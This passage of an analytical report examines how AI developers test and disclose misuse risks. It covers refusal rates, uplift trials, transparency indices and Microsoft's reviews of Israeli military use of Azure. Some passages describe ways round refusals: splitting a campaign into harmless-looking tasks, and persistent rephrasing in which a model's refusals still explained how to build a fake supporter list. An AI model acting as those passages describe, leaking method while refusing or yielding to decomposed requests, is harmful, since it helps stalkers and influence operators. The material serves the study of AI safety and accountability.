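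The problem with simulated people would arise at any score. This test could show that a model was clearly below Tier 2, but it could not show conclusively that a model had reached Tier 2. Anthropic is working on a more realistic test but released the model before finishing that test.

The only safeguard result Anthropic reports is that the fully trained models refused to take part in either scenario. It does not say how many attempts it made or describe any effort to get around the refusals, such as splitting a campaign into harmless-looking tasks. Real operators do bring such tasks to chatbots. For example, one Chinese user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports.

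### Refusal rates and persistent users

Anthropic gives refusal rates for some other kinds of misuse. It tested Mythos 5.1 in Claude Code, its programming tool, by making 61 malicious requests ten times each, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. Examples include requests for software to monitor someone without their consent. The model also refused 85.7% of 112 malicious computer tasks, some of which involved surveillance. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so ordinary customers may see more refusals.

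Users can try again after a refusal. In a test of 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's rules, the model gave a harmless response to all but one when each request came as a single message. In longer conversations with hostile users, only 90% of its responses were appropriate. In one conversation, the user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but its refusals described how someone could construct such a list.

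A simple calculation shows how much persistence could matter. If the model refuses each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − rⁿ

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a person who tries five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused a request will often refuse a reworded version too, so the true figure may be well below 41%. But the protection against a determined person is still weaker than a 90% refusal rate suggests.

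Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. If the people-finding firm built its app on Opus 5.5, it would have public notice that the model's refusals were less reliable in the area where the firm's customers could do the most harm.

### Judging the risk that remains

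Staff have to estimate the probability of the most serious dangers without a test that can reproduce them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, considers whether the model could replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It added classifiers that pass advanced biology requests to an older model. With these in place, it judged the risk of a catastrophe from such weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model.

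Outsiders cannot easily see how the scores lead to such a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of Anthropic's November system card, agrees that the newest model falls short of the same threshold. But he asks what number would have crossed it, and describes the assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes". Anthropic also does not give the score at which the influence test's Tier 2 range begins.

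The safeguards can also change after the card appears. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, two months after release. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking legitimate work, and it still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. Even so, a court could not rely on the June card to establish which safeguards were running on the day of an attack.

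### Comparing people with and without AI

A capable model may add little to what a malicious user could do with a search engine. To measure the difference, which specialists call uplift, researchers give the same task to people with and without AI:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose 200 volunteers try to find the address of a person who has agreed to take part. Researchers randomly assign half of them to use the people-finding app, and the rest have only the ordinary internet. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the app. If 70% succeed with the app and 30% without it, the uplift is 40 percentage points.

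The measured uplift depends on the volunteers' skill. Private investigators might succeed 90% of the time without the app, which leaves little room for improvement. Uplift also depends on whom the volunteers are asked to find, because a homeowner who appears in public records is easier to find than a woman who moved last month to get away from someone.

Uplift is also only part of what a company needs to know:

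extra cases of harm = number of people who try × uplift

If 20 of the app's two million customers are trying to track down a former partner, and they resemble the study's volunteers, an uplift of 40 percentage points means that eight more of them succeed. The study can measure the uplift but not how many customers are trying to do this.

Anthropic's actual trials are much smaller. For the June card, Anthropic gave seven chemists access to the model and three only the internet, and asked them to work on a chemical weapons scenario. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but with three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference. Anthropic calls the participants non-experts, presumably because weapons were not their field. All ten had PhDs, so the trial gives little information about people with no scientific training.

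Two studies from February 2026 recruited novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of novices doing complex biology in a real laboratory. The trial did not show that access to AI helped them complete the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. For example, if five out of 100 people finish without AI and eight out of 100 finish with it, the difference could be due to the AI or to chance.

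Participants with AI started tasks more easily and got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn cell handling better by watching than by reading. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026, so it is poor evidence that current models would not help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used only computer-based tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did coding tasks, usually one each. Such a study can show that AI helps novices answer questions about viruses, but those novices may still be unable to grow one.

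Another design gives every participant the AI and compares specialists with generalists. In June, Anthropic paired six biologists with AI experts and asked each pair for a plan to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested that the model had made up for the generalists' missing knowledge. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for its September card, with a newer model and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better. The newer model may have been a little less useful, but with so few teams, one strong biologist could also have reversed the result.

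Graders estimated that the June plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, against 16 hours with it. For the November model, which was tested on two different tasks, Mowshowitz quotes a figure of 15 working days without AI. Most of the November participants also said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but nobody in the exercise tried.

### What company self-audits leave out

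Early proposals for internal audits covered more than the search for malicious users. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, divided an audit into five stages. Auditors would examine the system's intended use and likely social effects, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and compare the results with the company's principles and plan any changes. Documents from each stage would go into a final audit report.

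By 2026, the largest developers were routinely testing each release and publishing much more than an internal audit would normally reveal. Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages. But much of the work on harm by third parties now consists of measuring dangerous abilities against thresholds and counting refusals.

In 2023, the US government obtained voluntary commitments from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other developers to test their models for safety before release. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten corporate self-audits to find out why models still showed widespread bias, including by race and gender. The audits concentrated on stopping hostile users in hypothetical scenarios. They left out real uses in education, creative work and public policy, and companies relied on AI models to approximate the effects on people.

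The review argues that the audits therefore neglected three kinds of harm. A model can portray a group of people in a demeaning way (representational harm), help deny them jobs or services (allocational harm), or work less well for them (quality-of-service harm). Suppose a school uses a model to mark essays, and the model gives lower marks to pupils who write in a particular dialect. The school is a third party in the developer's report, and the pupils are the affected people. Nobody has broken the usage policy or made a suspicious request, so a test that counts refusals cannot detect the problem.

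Ten audits are a small sample, and some practices have since improved. Anthropic bases its election test requests on patterns in real use, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests drawn from its live products. Anthropic also runs a standard test for stereotypes. One question describes an old and a young organiser at a book club and asks which was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. Mythos 5.1 gave the correct answer, "unknown", to every question of this kind. This result is reassuring about crude stereotypes, but the test does not measure whether a school's marks are fair.

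### A published test as evidence of foresight

To design a misuse test, a developer's staff must write down who might cause the harm and how. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested a scenario in which a political consultant uses the model to depress turnout among a rival's supporters. If a consultant later did this, Anthropic could hardly argue that nobody had thought of it. The test's inconclusive result would not help Anthropic much, because a developer can foresee a harm without being sure how capable its model is.

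Companies sometimes say outright that their models could be dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to a malicious actor, such as one developing a biological weapon. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

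A test is weaker evidence that a developer expected a harm if the developer ran it only as a precaution. OpenAI, for example, treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. If courts took every tested scenario as proof that the developer expected the harm, they would penalise the developers that thought of the most scenarios to test. A court could reasonably give more weight to what the developer found and what it did next.

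The same card may also help the developer's defence, since a description of refusal training, classifiers and repeated tests is evidence of care. The injured person would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have done more. Because the card predates any use by customers, it cannot show that the developer had warning of a particular consultant or stalker.

### Whether it pays not to look

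If tests create evidence, a company may prefer not to run them. This is the perverse incentive that Ramakrishnan describes, and the people-finding app shows when it would work. If the firm tests the app and learns of the danger, it must either pay for a check on address searches or face almost certain liability after an attack. If it never tests, it is liable only if a court decides that it should have known. Let q be the probability of that decision. In the terms of Judge Hand's formula, and leaving aside the cost of the test itself, ignorance is cheaper for the firm when

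q × P × L < B

With the earlier figures for a 10% yearly chance of an attack, that means q × $500,000 < $200,000, or q below 40%. So liability for what a company should have known removes the incentive only if courts impose it often enough. An injured person without internal documents has to show what a reasonable test would have found, which is harder than producing the company's own results. Published tests by other companies make it easier to show, so they raise q even for companies that publish nothing.

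Developers have less choice when the law requires them to assess risk. Anthropic's thresholds for influence campaigns come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But the framework covers systemic risks, which are unlikely to include one man's search for a former partner.

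Companies also have commercial reasons to test their models before release. *Auditing of AI* (2024) argues that audits help technology providers manage financial and reputational risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users, a claim it could not credibly make without tests. Anthropic also published the poor surveillance results for Opus 5.5, so fear of liability has not stopped it from disclosing unfavourable findings.

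Selective testing is harder to rule out. Anthropic says it may skip slow studies, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place. Both are sensible ways to save effort, but a company that wanted to avoid an awkward result could give the same reasons, and readers of the card could not tell which motive lay behind the decision.

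A company can also run a test and keep the results out of public documents. Anthropic redacted many of its internal measures of AI-driven research from the public version of its August 2026 risk report because they were sensitive. Redacted results still exist, so a court may be able to order the company to produce them. If staff discuss a danger but write nothing down, an injured person may have to rely on what the staff remember.

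The incentive is probably strongest for firms like the one behind the people-finding app. That firm publishes no system card, few outsiders would notice a missing test, and it may have no legal duty to assess the risk of stalking. Yet it is better placed than the model's developer to run the test, because it knows which records its app searches and what its customers ask for.

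## Surveys that compare what companies disclose

A single system card does not show whether its gaps are normal for the industry. Surveys of disclosure allow that comparison by applying the same questions to many companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has done this since 2023 for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products.

### How the index works

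Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, and 30 concern the model itself, including its risks. The other 36 concern what happens downstream, such as who uses the model and how the developer monitors it. The researchers assessed each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

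The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents themselves. An AI agent searched in parallel and often found information they had missed, though they had to check everything it returned. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and one company said its team was too busy.

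Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. All 13 companies then saw their draft scores and could reply. On average, each company clarified or corrected about 19 answers, and its score rose by almost ten points.

The scores depend partly on how much effort a company put in. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A company can put information in its own report that no outsider could have found, and companies that decline to write one may be more secretive anyway.

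### The results, and the fall since 2024

The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by two other firms that sell mainly to businesses, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

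Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a drop from the 2024 average of 58, but much of the drop comes from a change in which companies the index covered. The average for the nine companies included in both years fell much less, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, which lowered the overall average.

Scores are hard to compare even for the nine companies covered in both years, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers added 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones. They made several stricter. For instance, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a vague description of what its model could do, but no longer can. They relaxed others, in one case asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

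What particular companies stopped publishing is better evidence of a decline. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it enforced its usage policy with human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The 2025 assessment found much less on enforcement in the system card for o3. OpenAI described its enforcement process again in April 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it prohibited in Llama 2, but published no such list for Llama 4.

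Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### The indicators that bear on third parties

Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with harm by third parties. IBM earned as much credit for disclosing the water it used in training as it could have for disclosing how often it enforces its usage policy. Five groups, containing 29 indicators in all, are more relevant. The table shows the share of available points that companies earned in each group, which is also the average share of companies that satisfied each indicator in it. The averages for open-weight and closed developers are calculated from the company scores that Wan and colleagues published.

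| Group of indicators | All 13 developers | 5 open-weight developers | 8 closed developers | Developers with no points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and guidance for those who build on or use the model (5) | 75% | 64% | 83% | 1 |
| Usage policy and its enforcement (5) | 69% | 64% | 73% | 0 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 43% | 40% | 45% | 4 |
| Impact, including who uses the model (7) | 29% | 34% | 25% | 4 |
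| Amount and type of use (5) | 25% | 20% | 28% | 6 |

Companies disclose their usage rules far more readily than how those rules work in practice. All 13 companies say which uses they permit and prohibit, but none publishes detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. Without those statistics, outsiders cannot calculate what share of use is misuse.

The risk indicators show a similar pattern. Nine of the 13 companies (69%) list the risks they considered when developing the model, but only four (31%) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Five (38%) name the outside parties they hired to assess risk. Three (23%) publish tests of how well their safeguards work, and none publishes enough for an outsider to repeat those tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may fear lawsuits if they report risks, which is the perverse incentive Ramakrishnan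 describes.

Only Anthropic earned all five points on usage policy, including the one for enforcement statistics. IBM earned four. Every company earned the two points for saying who may use its model and for what, so IBM must have missed the point for its enforcement process, its enforcement statistics or regional differences in its policy. It most likely missed the one for statistics. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which sets out IBM's answers and scores, IBM states that it "does not monitor or log foundation model input" on watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that IBM can count few violations.

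None of the 100 indicators covers redress for affected people, such as a way to complain, have an account investigated or claim compensation. Earlier editions included indicators on whether companies explained their enforcement decisions and allowed appeals, but those were for users who had broken the rules, and the 2025 edition replaced them. The indicator on feedback also concerns users.

The closest indicator is on reporting misuse. A company earns the point if it says how to report an incident, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it will disclose the result. Under IBM's policy for its open-weight Granite models, reports go to its security team through HackerOne, a website for reporting software flaws. The policy applies to misuse that causes "material" harm in the real world, and IBM's executives decide what is material. IBM aims to respond within 48 hours "or as soon as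 possible", and it "may" disclose the incident. If the people-finding app ran on Granite, the former partner would have to find out which model it used and then file a report on a site meant for security researchers.

### Open-weight developers

Companies that release their models' weights scored higher on average than those that do not, by 50 points to 35. They led in all three parts of the index, with the largest gap on training data and computing power. But scores varied widely among the five open-weight developers. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30. Without IBM, the open-weight average would be 39, not far above the average for closed developers.

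Open-weight developers are also not necessarily transparent. Releasing a model's weights lets anyone run and study it, but the developer may say nothing about how it built the model or what people do with it. In four of the five groups in the table, closed developers disclosed more than open-weight ones, partly because developers cannot see how people use a model after downloading it.

The developer of an open model could still publish download figures, a list of products known to use the model, and incidents that others report to it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that companies report less on the impact of open models because they find the existing guidance hard to put into practice. As a result, the public has the least information about misuse of open models, which are also the models developers are least able to control.

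### Who carried out the tests

The index records whether a company publishes its test results. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether published results include enough context for readers to judge them. They reviewed 20 reports on tests of advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025. Some were by developers, such as OpenAI's system card for o1 and DeepSeek's paper on R1. Others were by outside bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The paper uses "auditing" for all such testing, even when a developer's own staff do it.

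The researchers gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine features. They scored only what the report disclosed, so a report that said nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, could earn full marks for that feature. The average was 0.86 out of 2.

| Information about the test | Reports that gave it | Reports that omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' expertise | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Auditors' background, such as their record of past evaluations | 3 of 20 | 85% |
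| How auditors were chosen, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 of 20 | 85% |
| Access to the model, computing resources and time | 7 of 20 | 65% |

Even the three reports that gave some information on contracts or conflicts of interest gave it mostly about the people hired for comparison with the AI, not the main auditing team.

These omissions make it harder to judge how reassuring a test result is. Suppose a report says that testers failed to get a model to help track down a former partner. That result is much more reassuring if they had two months and a version without safeguards than if they had two days and only the public chatbot. In the second case, a patient stalker might still succeed. A reader would also want to know whether the developer was paying the testers and could choose not to hire them again.

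None of the 20 reports described what would make its findings out of date. A change in safeguards can do that within weeks. For example, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks two months after release.

The researchers hand-picked a small sample, so the percentages may not hold for every report. The reports are also older than Anthropic's long 2026 system cards. But Staufer and colleagues found a similar gap in 21 laws, standards and company policies on AI testing. Only eight called for information on matters such as conflicts of interest, and only two for information on auditors' access and resources.

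The index itself does well by this standard. Wan and colleagues list each researcher's ties to AI companies and disclose that their Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and IBM. They say these ties did not affect the scores. IBM's first place does not show that they did, but the disclosure lets readers take the partnership into account.

### A high score and a low rate of harm

A company earns a point in the index by publishing something specific enough to meet the definition. In most cases, the researchers could not check whether it was true. A point also does not mean that the practice is good. IBM earned one for saying that it does not work with any government body on testing its models after release, because a clear "no" counts as well as a "yes".

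Companies can also earn points by saying that they lack the information and naming who has it. This probably helps to explain how Writer earned all five points on the amount and type of use, although no company published detailed usage statistics. Writer and IBM told the researchers that the businesses using their models do not share much of this information with them. Knowing this, a regulator can ask those businesses instead, but the total amount of use, which is needed to calculate how often harm occurs, is still missing.

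IBM's score of 95 and xAI's score of 14 are not evidence of how often people misuse their models. A company could score 71 without earning any points in the five groups most relevant to third parties. The index would not include the people-finding firm, because it builds on someone else's model.

To find out more about actual harm, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents covering 13 model providers. It found that the providers report child sexual abuse material, but that outsiders cannot tell how common other kinds of misuse are. Since 2025, even the companies with the best practices had made only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress.

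Commercial pressure is unlikely to close this gap. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 on the index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for information because they take on some of the model's risks. Companies don't lose sales by withholding information from the woman whose former partner is looking for her, because she is not a customer.

### Disclosure as a basis for later checks

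Staufer and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company or auditor discloses. They argue that other industries have the same problem and deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, and that explicit disclosure is a first step toward both. Disclosure gives others a claim to test. If the people-finding firm states publicly that it reviews every search for a home address within 24 hours, a former employee can contradict it, and a court can compare the statement with the firm's logs.

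This defence works only for specific statements, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to respond "in a timely manner". The index has led companies to be more specific, partly by giving them an example of a good answer to each question. Wan and colleagues found that answers became more uniform in 2025 as a result, and IBM's followed the examples closely. The index has also led companies to disclose new information. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft, although they had promised the US government that they would take such measures. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their protections, some of them for the first time.

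*Audit Cards* proposes a checklist for reports on AI tests. It covers who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They could add this information to an existing system card and redact sensitive details. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts. Two said policymakers have little time and often read such reports only at a high level, and four saw value in setting priorities for each group of readers. The extra work could be a burden for small auditing organisations.

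Under the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk. This makes it easier to see which companies have a policy. Comparing how often harm happens would also require common definitions and units, which are scarce across the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist.

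Accurate figures from two companies can still mislead anyone who compares them. Suppose two people-finding firms each ban 300 accounts for stalking in a year. One divides by its 10 million registered accounts and reports three bans per 100,000. The other divides by its two million monthly users and reports 15 per 100,000. If the first firm also has two million monthly users, both firms have the same rate of bans per monthly user. A standard would have to specify the denominator, define stalking, and require each firm to estimate how many cases it missed.

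## Outside reviews that a company commissions

When someone accuses a company of letting a customer misuse its technology, the company can hire outsiders to investigate. Unlike researchers who score public documents, these investigators can interview staff and read internal records, but the company sets the terms of their work.

Microsoft commissioned two such reviews in 2025, after reports that the Israeli military was using the company's technology against Palestinians. The third party is the military, as Microsoft's customer, and the affected people are Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who had no say in the contract.

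### The May 2025 review

An Associated Press investigation in February 2025 found that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. Microsoft employees also raised concerns. The company carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm for "additional fact-finding".

Microsoft (2025) announced the result on May 15. After interviewing dozens of employees and studying documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It also found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

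According to the same statement, Microsoft cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies provide. Microsoft acknowledged that its reviews did not cover either.

Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, reported that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report. The company also did not answer when they asked whether it or the firm had consulted the Israeli military. Readers therefore had only Microsoft's wording of the conclusion and could not compare it with the firm's.

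### The Guardian's report and the Covington review

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets published a much more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's version of the joint investigation, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. According to these sources, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a customised, separate area of Azure. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

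The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of such surveillance, "including through the external review it commissioned". It used the clean result from May as evidence that it had no warning. Nine days later, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm.

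On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

By then, the recordings were probably gone. In a Guardian extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, sources say Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report. The unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. As with the surveillance platform in Mali, the company could withdraw its service but not shut down the customer's operation.

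| | May 2025 review | Covington review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Microsoft and an unnamed outside firm | Covington & Burling, with a technical consultant |
| Main allegation | Use of Azure and AI to target or harm people in Gaza | Storage of calls from mass surveillance on Azure |
| Evidence examined | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
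| Published result | "No evidence to date" | Evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report |
| Full report published | No | No |

Microsoft's policy is not to open a customer's files in this type of investigation, and the Covington review had the same two gaps as the first review.

### Why the May review missed the storage

The Covington team found its evidence without opening the ministry's files, and some of the relevant evidence was in Microsoft's own records. Customer privacy therefore cannot be the whole reason that Microsoft found nothing in May.

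The Guardian had given Covington a much better starting point by naming a unit, a country and a type of data. Microsoft called the new allegations "precise". Checking a storage account in the Netherlands is much easier than looking for any sign of harm in all of a defence ministry's contracts.

Staff may also have withheld information from reviewers. *Microsoft president*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that senior people at Microsoft suspected some workers in Israel of concealing information when the earlier reviewers questioned them. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the human rights institute IHRB, concludes that Microsoft was cleared "partly because those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has not published a finding on this, but the head of its Israeli subsidiary left in 2026, after an investigation into the subsidiary's work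 with the ministry.

Some employees may not have been free to talk in interviews. In 2026, Microsoft said it would review how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. An engineer with such a clearance may know what a military customer is storing but be forbidden to tell their own employer. Interviews are a poor way to investigate a secret project if the people who know most about it aren't allowed to discuss it.

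Globes reports that Microsoft learned in 2021 that Unit 8200 intended to move 70% of its data to Azure, though it is unclear whether this included intercepted calls. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files. "It's pretty clear what it is," the source said. Microsoft maintains that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. If the source is right, people inside the company had enough information to suspect the misuse years before the Guardian's report, without opening any of the unit's files.

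### Customer privacy and the people in the recordings

Brad Smith gave two principles for the Covington review: Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it protects its customers' privacy, so it does not read their content in such investigations. The privacy principle is reasonable, because a hospital would be reluctant to keep patients' records with a cloud company that opened its customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation.

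Critics answer that the policy leaves Microsoft dependent on others to find misuse. A 2026 shareholder proposal, published by the Intercommunity Peace & Justice Center, points out that the Guardian discovered this case and Microsoft's own human rights checks did not. Smith partly conceded this when he thanked the newspaper, saying its sources "had information we could not access". The proposal overstates Microsoft's admission by saying the company confirmed that its cloud was storing mass surveillance data. Microsoft confirmed only "elements" of the Guardian's report and has never said what the files contained.

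The people in the recordings also have a claim to privacy. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Microsoft's handling of their data, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. If the Guardian's report is right, Microsoft's promise of confidentiality to its customer also protected the customer's recordings of other people's private calls.

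Microsoft could have learned more without reading any files, as the reporters did by talking to people who had worked in the unit. In May 2026, five rights groups asked in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* whether the company had consulted affected people or experts acting for them. Microsoft's final account of the investigation describes no such consultation, although Microsoft did give the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms.

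### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

A clean result is more reassuring the more likely the reviewers were to find misuse if it existed. Invented figures for the people-finding app can illustrate this.

Suppose a newspaper accuses a detective agency of using the app to trace women who have left violent partners, and an outsider thinks the accusation is 50% likely to be true. The app firm hires reviewers, who interview staff and read emails but do not look at the agency's searches. If the agency is misusing the app, the reviewers have a 20% chance of finding out. If it is not, they always report finding nothing.

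In 100 such cases, 50 agencies are misusing the app. The reviewers catch 10 of them and miss 40. They also find nothing at the 50 innocent agencies, so 90 reviews come back clean, 40 of them for agencies that are misusing the app. A clean review therefore lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance of misuse only from 50% to about 44% (40 of 90).

In general, if p is the probability of misuse before the review and d is the chance that reviewers would detect it, the probability after a clean result is

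p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the reviewers could read the searches and would catch nine in ten guilty agencies, a clean result would lower the estimated chance that an agency is guilty from 50% to 9%. A second review like the first, with an independent one-in-five chance of detection, would lower the estimate only from 44% to 39%. If the new reviewers relied on the same staff and emails, they would probably miss the same things, and the estimate would hardly change.

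The reviewers in this example miss four out of five guilty agencies, but they never accuse an innocent one, so a single finding of misuse proves that it happened. Real reviewers do make mistakes, but they have little reason to invent evidence against a company that pays them. Covington's finding therefore deserves more weight than the clean result in May.

Nobody has published an estimate of d for either Microsoft review. One miss is not enough to estimate it, but the May reviewers could evidently fail to detect a very large store of data on the company's own servers.

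The Covington finding concerns the use of storage and AI services and leaves open the original question of whether anyone used the recordings to choose targets. The Guardian's sources say that Unit 8200 did, but Microsoft has not said either way. Microsoft's financial statements and emails could hardly prove or disprove the claim, because the military made the decisions to strike internally.

### The final summary, June 2026

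Microsoft publicly closed the investigation on June 4, 2026, when it released its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington had completed its work, and the factual findings had not changed since September.

The rest of the summary mainly covers prevention. Microsoft promised better human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, and regular reviews of its policies as political conditions change. It also promised employees clearer guidance and more ways to report concerns, including anonymously. These changes address plausible weaknesses in the May review, especially its reliance on what staff chose to say. Microsoft gave outsiders no way to judge whether the changes work.

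The summary also leaves out much of what the rights groups had requested. They wanted the full findings, a list of the military units and services the reviewers examined, and an account of any remaining business with Unit 8200. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that the summary does not mention the departures at Microsoft Israel either. Microsoft also does not explain in the summary how the clean result of May 2025 came about.

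Microsoft describes its internal investigations as "attorney-directed", which may help it withhold their findings in a lawsuit. In the United States, confidential communications between a company and its lawyers are usually privileged, so a court will not normally order the company to hand them over. Ordinary business records are usually not privileged, so a Palestinian family that sued Microsoft might obtain the storage figures but not Covington's analysis of them.

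At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on how well the company's human rights checks prevent misuse by customers. The proposal failed, with more than 26% of votes in favor, according to GeekWire. The 2026 proposal makes a similar request.

Microsoft still disclosed more than it had to. EFF, a digital rights group that signed the letter to Microsoft, gave the company credit for investigating and suspending services, but criticised Google and Amazon, which also serve the Israeli defence ministry, for being less responsive. A rival that commissions no review may even gain the customer.

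### Human rights impact assessments

A company can also commission a review before anyone makes a specific accusation. In a human rights impact assessment, reviewers identify how a company's products could harm people's rights, judge how closely the company is involved, and recommend what it should do. They usually follow the UN Guiding Principles, which distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it.

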